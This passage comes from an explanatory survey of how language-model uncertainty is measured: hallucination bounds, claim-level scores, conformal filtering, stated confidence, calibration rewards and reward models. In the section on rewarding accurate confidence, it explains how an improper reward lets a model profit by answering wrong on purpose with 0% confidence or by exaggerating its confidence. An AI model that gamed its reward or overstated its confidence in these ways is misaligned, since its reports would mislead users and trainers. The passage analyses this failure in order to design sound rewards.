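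The proof uses an old method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the facts in a training set appear only once, then about 20% of the facts in new text will be ones the training set didn't contain. A model whose probabilities match the text must therefore give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

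hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where *n* is the number of training documents. With a million documents and a share of 0.20, the last term is 0.007 and the one before it is usually tiny. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 19% of its statements of this kind. If its miscalibration were 0.15, the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 4%.

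The theorem assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely. Relaxing these assumptions weakens the result. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate, but its probabilities would not match those of ordinary text. They argue, much as Nakkiran and colleagues do, that base models should be calibrated because training is not finished if rescaling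 the probabilities could still lower the loss.

"Calibration" refers to different things in these works:

| Work | What receives the probability | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | A token: the letter of a listed option | How often that option is correct |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | A claim: the leading answer, with its wordings pooled | How often it agrees with the reference answer |
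| Kalai and Vempala | A fact, with its wordings pooled | How often the fact appears in text |
| Kalai and colleagues | A string, with one permitted wording per fact | How often such strings appear in text, checked at a single threshold |

Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on tokens but mostly produced gibberish, so their calibration did not measure factual accuracy. Likewise, the GPT-4 base model's well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answer letters don't show how often it hallucinates in open-ended text.

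The theorem does not rule out using shares to detect errors. Suppose a calibrated model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. Almost any date it produces will be wrong, but ten sampled answers will all be different 88% of the time, which is a clear warning.

### Using a tuned reasoning model

Most people have access only to tuned models, which often reason before they answer, so they can't rely on the result for base models. They can still run the whole process several times, including the reasoning, and measure the share of final answers that match, instead of reading the token probability of one answer. But this share is a raw score, and they have to check how it relates to accuracy.

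The next step is to collect questions of the intended kind with known answers and measure how often the leading answer is right at each level of agreement. If the leading answer has a share of at least 0.9 on 200 questions and is right on 150 of them, the reported confidence for that range should be 0.75, with a margin of about 6 points either way. This correction should then be tested on a separate set of questions, and checked again after any change to the model, prompt, temperature or number of runs. If the runs agree on nearly every question, the correction can provide little more than the model's average accuracy.

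Two methods are meant to reduce the need for known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recalibrates a reasoning model using agreement among its own samples. Its results were similar at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9, and similar whether answers were grouped by meaning or matched exactly. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base version of a model to correct the tuned one, which is possible only if the developer has released both. Neither method can be relied on to detect a falsehood that the model learned from its training text, so even a small set of questions with known answers is still worth collecting.

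## Scoring single claims inside long answers

Comparing repeated answers works well when each answer makes one claim. A page about the museum might make 25 claims. A second run might describe the founder and the building but leave out the opening date. Although the two pages don't contradict each other, a program that groups whole answers by meaning will put them in different groups. The model then looks uncertain about everything, and the score doesn't show which sentence to check.

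Researchers score each claim in a long answer separately. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) note in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that most existing uncertainty methods cannot be applied directly to such claims.

### Splitting the text

Usually a language model rewrites the text as a list of short claims with one fact each. "The museum opened in 1987 in a former mill" becomes one claim about the date and one about the building.

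Measured accuracy depends on the size of the unit being scored. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write biographies and had a language model check them against Wikipedia. The checker marked 72% of the claims as correct, but only 46% of the sentences, which held about five claims each. If errors were independent, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be fully correct (0.72⁵). Either errors cluster in the same sentences or the checker was more lenient with sentences. Papers that report accuracy or confidence for long text therefore need to state which unit they scored.

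### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, score claims using the token probabilities from a single text. They point out that a model choosing its next word may be uncertain about three things:

- which claim to make next, such as the museum's location or its opening date
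- how to word it, such as "autumn" or "fall"
- what its content should be, such as autumn or spring

Only uncertainty about content suggests that the claim may be false. Their score, *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP), is meant to keep that part and discard the rest:

CCP(word) = Σ P(alternatives that entail the original) / Σ P(alternatives that entail or contradict the original)

To compute a word's claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the program takes the ten most likely words at that position, including the one the model wrote. It substitutes each into the claim, and an entailment classifier compares the new version with the original, both cut off after that word. "Entailment" counts as the same meaning and "contradiction" as a different answer to the same question. "Neutral" means the word would have started a different kind of claim, so the program ignores it. Function words such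 as "the" and "in" get a CCP of 1. The claim's score is the product of its words' CCPs.

Suppose the model has correctly written "The museum opened in autumn", and these were the probabilities after "opened in":

| Word | Probability | Classifier's label | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "autumn" | 0.24 | Entailment | Both sums |
| "fall" | 0.16 | Entailment | Both sums |
| "spring" | 0.02 | Contradiction | Lower sum only |
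| "Leeds" | 0.40 | Neutral | Neither |
| "1987" | 0.10 | Neutral | Neither |

The CCP of "autumn" is 0.40 / 0.42, or 0.95. Suppose also that "opened" had a probability of 0.50, because the model might have first described what the museum houses or where it stands. Those would be different claims, so the CCP of "opened" is 1. If every other word has probability 1, the plain product of the probabilities is 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12, while the CCP of the claim is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

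If the page also states that the museum has forty rooms, and the model gives "forty" a probability of 0.50 with the rest spread over other numbers, both methods score this claim 0.50. A program that flags claims whose plain product is below 0.4 would flag the correct claim about autumn and pass the one about rooms, although the model was far less sure of the number of rooms. CCP correctly scores the claim about autumn higher.

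Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) in effect adds up the probabilities of the alternatives for one word that would make the same claim, then rescales the total to leave out alternatives that would make a different kind of claim. The score depends less on wording as a result, but it doesn't measure whether the claim is true, so a false claim can still score close to 1.

### The biography experiments

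Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 people per language, written by seven models that are now far behind the best. FactScore, an automatic checker, compared each English claim with Wikipedia, and people checked the claims in the other languages. The table shows how well each score separated unsupported claims from supported ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model and language | CCP | Plain product | P(True) |
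|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

CCP scored highest in every row, but its lead was small for GPT-4 in Arabic and Yi in Chinese. On 100 English claims that people checked by hand, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, even though FactScore has access to Wikipedia. This comparison favours CCP because FactScore gives only a yes or no, and finer-grained scores can raise AUROC. Computing CCP added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time to split the text.

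Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the checker in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). CCP scored 0.61 to 0.74 over five combinations of model and language, and the best alternative in each scored 0.61 to 0.65. P(True) tied with CCP in Chinese. Many of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the test is only partly independent.

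The method has several weak points:

- *Matching claims to words.* After splitting the text, the program has to find which of the original words each claim came from. This failed for about 5% of Vicuna's claims, which the researchers left out.
- *Judging fragments.* The classifier sees unfinished text. If the next word might have been "the", the fragment "The museum opened in the" doesn't show whether "autumn" or "spring" would have followed. The results also depend on how much text the classifier sees. Giving it everything in the sentence up to that word, instead of only the claim's own words, lowered Vicuna's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59.
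- *Access to probabilities.* OpenAI's service returned at most five alternatives per token, and using five instead of ten cost about 0.02 in AUROC. Some services return no probabilities at all.

Fadeeva and colleagues did not test calibration, so a CCP of 0.95 should not be read as a 95% chance that the claim is true.

### Checking whether a claim recurs

Another approach is to sample more texts and see whether they make the same claim. Vashurin and colleagues ruled this out for single claims, because sampled texts may differ too much and leave some claims out. Bouchard and colleagues found that it works fairly well. Their simplest version uses an entailment classifier to estimate the probability that each of *m* sampled texts entails the claim, and averages the results:

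score(claim) = (1/*m*) × Σ P(text entails claim), summed over the sampled texts

They compared this with two methods that need more computation. One builds a network linking claims to the texts that entail them, and scores each claim by how central it is. The other, adapted from Farquhar and colleagues, turns each claim into a question and measures how consistently the model answers it. The tests covered biographies and texts on science and geography written by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

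| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model runs for a text with 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entailment, ten texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Network of claims and texts | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| A question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | About 175 |

Average entailment did about as well as the network with a third of the computation, and sampling more than five texts hardly improved its results. The question method did badly partly because small claims are hard to turn into questions with only one correct answer. For the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor, a natural question is what her profession was, but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers.

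A text that doesn't mention a claim lowers the claim's average entailment, just as a contradiction does. A true but minor fact that appears in two of ten texts scores about 0.2. The score therefore includes uncertainty about which claim comes next, which CCP was designed to remove. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a version closer to CCP, dividing each text's entailment probability by the sum of its entailment and contradiction probabilities. It did worse than plain entailment in all ten combinations of model and dataset. One possible reason is that models mention well-known facts more often and are also more often right about them, so a claim that other texts leave out is more likely to be wrong. Another is that when a text doesn't mention the claim, both probabilities are small and unreliable, so dividing by their sum adds noise.

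Average entailment is better for choosing which claims to check than for estimating the probability that a claim is true. Most of the claim scores were at best moderately calibrated, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was rarely below 10 percentage points. But removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

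These results don't show whether recurrence beats CCP. Bouchard and colleagues left out methods that use token probabilities, and the tests of CCP used older models and different texts.

### Ranking claims within one answer

Automatic checkers also make mistakes, which distort these comparisons. FactScore agreed with people on only 77% of the 100 English claims both had checked. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this problem by using tasks that have exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices, so a program can mark every entry without a judge. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

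Scores based on token probabilities were poor at telling correct entries from incorrect ones within the same answer, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Uncertainty about wording or order can't explain this, because each entry has one correct form and a fixed place. The tasks involve calculation and copying rather than recalling facts, so the figures may differ for biographies.

Amit and colleagues distinguish ranking items within one answer from ranking items pooled from many answers. A score can do well on the pooled test by giving high values to everything in easy answers and low values to everything in hard ones. That doesn't help a reader who wants to know which claim to check in a single answer, so a pooled AUROC may overstate how useful the score is to them.

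They also found that errors lead to more errors. When 15% of the earlier entries were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. In a task that involved translating DNA letters, the model made more mistakes after they replaced correct earlier entries with wrong ones. A claim late in a text may have a high probability only because it fits an earlier false claim. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate, but their AUROC was about 23% lower than that of similar models without it.

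### Removing claims or making them vaguer

A program can also use the scores to edit the answer until it meets a chosen error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. For an error rate of 10%, it could work as follows:

1. Collect 99 answers, split them into claims, score each claim and label it true or false.
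2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.
3. Sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. In a new answer, remove every claim that scores below this threshold.

In general, with *n* labelled answers and an error rate of α, the program takes the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The result is a guarantee about the whole edited answer:

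P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds on average over new questions of the same kind as the labelled ones, but not for each question or topic separately. It applies to whole answers, so it isn't a credence in any one claim. For example, if every edited answer has ten claims and one answer in ten contains a single false claim, 99% of the remaining claims are true. A poor score doesn't break the guarantee, but it forces the program to remove more true claims to meet it, possibly all of them, since an empty answer always passes.

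Removing claims can also leave gaps in an argument, for example if a later step depends on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by also requiring the remaining claims to be coherent.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. They sample 100 answers to a question, group them by meaning and start with the most common group. They then add groups with similar meanings until the included groups' total share of the answers reaches a threshold. A language model writes a claim that covers the included answers and excludes the others. They use labelled examples to set the threshold high enough to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

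The model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born and first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. A vaguer version of the answer, a major centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was correct. On SimpleQA, a small Llama model that made its answers vaguer in this way was correct more often than GPT-4o.

That comparison shows a drawback of the method as well as its benefit, because the small model was answering easier questions. The answers became steadily less informative as the threshold rose. "Born in Kyiv" entails "born in Ukraine", so a coherent credence in the vaguer claim can never be lower than the credence in the original. Anyone who publishes a figure for the vaguer claim should not present it as a figure for the original.

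### How people use the scores

Showing people which parts of an answer are uncertain doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed everyone the same prewritten AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it for each word, for each reasoning step or for the whole answer. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

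| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |

People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw it for each reasoning step did less checking of their own. Seeing uncertainty for each reasoning step or for the whole answer also made people less confident in their final answers. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

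Some participants found the highlighted words helpful, but others called them "visual noise". The word display used raw token probabilities, which also reflect uncertainty about wording and about what to mention next, while the other two displays used confidence figures the model had written itself. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of smaller units from the effect of a worse score. A fairer test would highlight whole claims using CCP or recurrence, and compare that with random highlighting of the same claims.

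## Asking the model to state its confidence

Another way to get a model's confidence in a claim is to ask for it. If a model replies "The museum opened in 1987. Confidence: 60%", the 60% applies to the claim, however it is worded, so there is no need to add up probabilities across different wordings. Stated confidences also don't have to sum to 1 across claims, so several true claims can all get high confidence. The method needs only one run and works with services that hide token probabilities.

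A model asked for its confidence generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with how often such answers are right.

### Training GPT-3 to give percentages

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow each answer with its confidence as a percentage. They built a test called CalibratedMath from 21 kinds of arithmetic task, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ from people's, so it could not do well by copying the way people express doubt.

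For each sub-task, Lin and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and used the share that were right as the training label for every answer. If GPT-3 got 32% of one kind of subtraction right, all 100 answers received the label "32%", including the wrong ones. This label is crude; as they point out, it could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

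The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested the model on two other types of question. "Multi-answer" questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208", have several correct answers and were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% in training. "Multiply-divide" questions have one correct answer and were harder. The table gives the mean squared error of each confidence score (the Brier score, where lower is better).

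| Confidence score | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentages did best on questions with several correct answers, which split the token probability between them. But this splitting can't fully explain the result, because it doesn't affect the probability of "True", which also did badly. Lin and colleagues think that score overfitted to the training questions. On Multiply-divide, where the probability isn't split, the stated percentages did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

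### Asking without extra training

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models, all trained with human feedback, to state their confidence. For comparison, they also sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group. Because of this grouping, different wordings of the same answer can't explain the differences in calibration error below.

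| Model and question set | Share of ten samples | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated probabilities were closer to its accuracy than probabilities estimated from how often it repeated an answer across samples, especially when it had to propose four answers and give each a probability. When Claude 1 stated a probability for a single guess, it was less well calibrated than with sampling on two of the three question sets. The best of these methods still left a large calibration error on TruthfulQA. All five models are now obsolete, but the study made stated confidence a standard method.

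### The argument for explicit reports

Wagner and Abend argue that stating the probability is also the sound method in theory. A model's answers come out as often as the events they describe only if the model estimates the chances correctly and picks answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Training for correct answers breaks the second condition, as in the biased coin example. If the question asks for the probability itself, only the estimate has to be right, because stating it is then the correct answer.

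In one of Wagner and Abend's examples, two models answer a question about a person's date of birth. One gives a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Some researchers have compared such hedges with the probability of generating the date, and treated a mismatch as unfaithful. Wagner and Abend reply that both models should give that date every time if they have no better candidate, so the probability of generating it doesn't indicate how doubtful the date is.

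They accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they blame the models rather than the method. Ordinary further training can improve the stated probabilities, whereas correcting the token probabilities would mean changing the training text or the loss.

Stating its best estimate is the model's best policy only if the training rewards accurate numbers. A model trained only on text will write the number people would write in that context, and one trained to please raters will write a number they like, which may be too high if the reward penalises hedging.

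As a simple test, Toney-Wails and Wails used ten random events with known odds, including the coin and die described earlier. When they asked DeepSeek's model to pick a playing card uniformly at random, it gave the seven of hearts every time, with an average token probability of 0.994 instead of 1 in 52, or 0.019. Both models in the study could still state the correct odds. This supports Wagner and Abend, but only weakly, because the evidence is a few example chats about textbook odds. Odds that the model has to work out from unfamiliar evidence would be a harder test.

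Dixon found that token probabilities were more accurate than the probabilities models wrote in their answers. Small models of the GPT-4 generation classified short market summaries as showing appetite for risk, avoidance of risk, a mixture or too little information. On 200 summaries, the category whose phrase had the highest token probability was correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the category with the highest written probability. The written probabilities also had a Brier score that was worse by 0.144.

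The correct labels in this test came from a manual check of what each summary said, not from what the market did next. The test therefore measures how well a model classifies text, which may favour phrase probabilities. In a separate experiment with exactly known probabilities, the entropy of the raw phrase probabilities barely correlated with the true uncertainty until Dixon applied a fitted correction. So the phrases carried information missing from the printed numbers, but their raw probabilities were not credences either. These results are compatible with Wagner and Abend's conclusion, because they argue about which output to train a model to get right, while Dixon measured which output of an existing model is more informative.

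### How wording comes back

A stated confidence is one of several strings the model could produce. Suppose that after an answer the model assigns "90%" a probability of 0.40, "80%" 0.35 and "70%" 0.25. A program that takes the most likely string will report 90%, but the weighted average is 0.40 × 90 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 = 81.5%. A user can calculate this average from the token probabilities or, without access to them, estimate it by asking for the confidence several times and averaging the answers.

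Rounding habits also affect the confidence a model states. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people express doubt and notes that they often say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners treat multiples of five as approximate. Models learn from text written by people with these habits, and further training can add new ones. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3 would print a percentage only if that exact figure appeared in its training examples.

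How the question is asked matters more. On SciQ, the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.234 when Tian and colleagues asked for one guess and its probability together. The error fell to 0.065 when they asked for four guesses instead of one. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The error was 0.340 when Tian and colleagues asked for a single answer first and its probability in a second message. A published calibration figure for stated confidence therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it.

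Words are vaguer than numbers. According to studies reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Its meaning also changes with the subject. Listeners took it to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. People may also hedge to be polite, and someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt.

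Models also distort hedges when they read them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models to put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty. Seven of the ten models gave numbers similar to people's when the statements could not be checked, as in "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". When the statements could be checked, whether they were true affected the models' estimates of what the speaker believed much more than it affected people's.

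Belem and colleagues also gave ChatGPT two similar passages in which scientists called a finding "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The second headline no longer reports how confident the scientists in the passage were, though it may be better journalism. Confidence can change in the same way when one model summarises another's hedged answer.

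One remedy is to measure how often the model is right when it uses each phrase. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of phrases, ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and first converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. They then replaced the survey values with the model's measured accuracy for each phrase on separate questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.241 to 0.082. But someone who sees only the phrase will still interpret it in their own way, so the program should show the measured number too.

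### Rewarding accurate confidence

To train a model to state accurate probabilities, developers need a reward whose expected value is highest when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right. A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability against what happened, and rules with this property, such as the Brier score, are called *proper*.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with a reward for correctness. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

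reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Suppose the chance that the museum opened in 1987 is 0.6. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. When *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the chance that the museum opened in 1978 is 0.3, answering 1978 earns at most 0.09 on average.

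Small changes to the formula can ruin this property:

- *Dropping the reward for correctness.* An honest 60% then earns −0.24 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose.
- *Replacing the squared error with the logarithm.* The logarithmic score is also proper, but an honest 60% now earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the absurd answer again earns 0. A larger reward for correctness only moves the problem to harder questions. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded, which the logarithm is not.
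- *Replacing the squared error with the plain distance between confidence and correctness.* If the chance is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average distance of 0.48 and stating 100% gives 0.40, so the model learns to exaggerate.

Some recent methods have a related fault. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two published rewards that are not proper. One of them uses the distance between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

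*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also derives a practical interpretation of the squared-error reward. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least *t*, and scores 1 − *t* for accepting a right answer, −*t* for accepting a wrong one and 0 for rejecting it. A user with a threshold of 0.75 then gains 0.25 by accepting a right answer and loses 0.75 by accepting a wrong one. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the reward above. Training on this reward therefore gives equal weight to cautious and relaxed users, without fixing a threshold in advance.

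### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model generated its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence level. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

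| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model trained to give the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

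The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. The model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of these sets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 1. A user can check for this without knowing the right answer by sampling several answers to a question and adding up the average confidence the model states for each distinct one.

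Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a weakness in this kind of training. Before training, models state only a few high confidence values. In three small open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes, and they prove that the push towards or away from a number is proportional to how often the model writes it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" hardly learns when to use it.

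After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B had a lower calibration error, but its stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues address this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value, but learns the reasoning only from the right answers.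 Across 16 tests and five versions of reinforcement learning, they report lower calibration errors and better separation of right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

Other successors change what the model reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains on the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a whole distribution of answers.

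### How far to trust recent models

Models without such training often state confidences far from their accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues analyzed five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44 percentage points. In some cases, the models tended to express more certainty when they were wrong than when they were right. Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen reasoning model's stated confidence was far worse calibrated than the agreement between its samples, whereas Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence to be the better calibrated of the two for GPT-4. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the figures don't show how well calibrated today's strongest models are.

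There is better evidence that strong models' stated probabilities fit the rest of their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet at stated odds. The researchers then inferred a single number for each case from some of the replies and tested whether it could predict the others.

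For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred number, especially in strong models. Strong models were also less likely to contradict themselves, for example by calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet on it at 2 to 1. But Smolin and Wilder tested coherence, not accuracy, so a model that overestimated every chance and bet accordingly could do equally well on their test.

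## Scoring answers with reward models

Training a model to state accurate confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, requires knowing which answers are right. Much of what people ask has no answer key, so developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and train a *reward model* to predict them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train language models and to pick the best of several sampled responses.

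A reward model gives a whole response one score, which is used to predict which response people will prefer. The score can change a great deal when only the wording changes. Because it covers the whole response, people may mistake it for confidence in what the response claims.

### What a reward score measures

Most reward models rest on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

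P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

For two answers A and B, A's score minus B's is the log-odds that people prefer A. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

A single score has no fixed meaning, because the predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores. Adding 3 to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. But if someone put B's score into the formula by itself and read the result as a credence, they would get 0.73 before the change and 0.98 after it.

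The difference between two scores isn't a credence either. People may prefer a response because it is clearer, longer or more polite, so two responses that make the same true claim can get different scores, and so can two false ones. The 0.88 would be a credence in A's claim only if exactly one of the two responses were true and people always chose the true one.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

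Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways to turn a language model into a reward model. An *explicit* reward model reads the prompt and response and takes the network's internal activations at the end of the text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An *implicit* reward model uses string probabilities:

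score(response) = β × log [P(response | prompt) / P_ref(response | prompt)]

Here P_ref is the string probability before training and β is a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model of this kind, so raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to write it.

The implicit score measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how large it is. If β is 1, a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million scores 2.3, while one whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 scores only 0.69. A high implicit score therefore doesn't show that the model is likely to write the response.

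The two kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss, yet earlier studies had found that implicit models rank new responses less accurately. To find out why, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair of responses changes the score of a third. They kept the activations fixed to simplify the mathematics.

1. *In an explicit model*, the third response gains if its activations are more like those of the chosen response than those of the rejected one. Activations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too.
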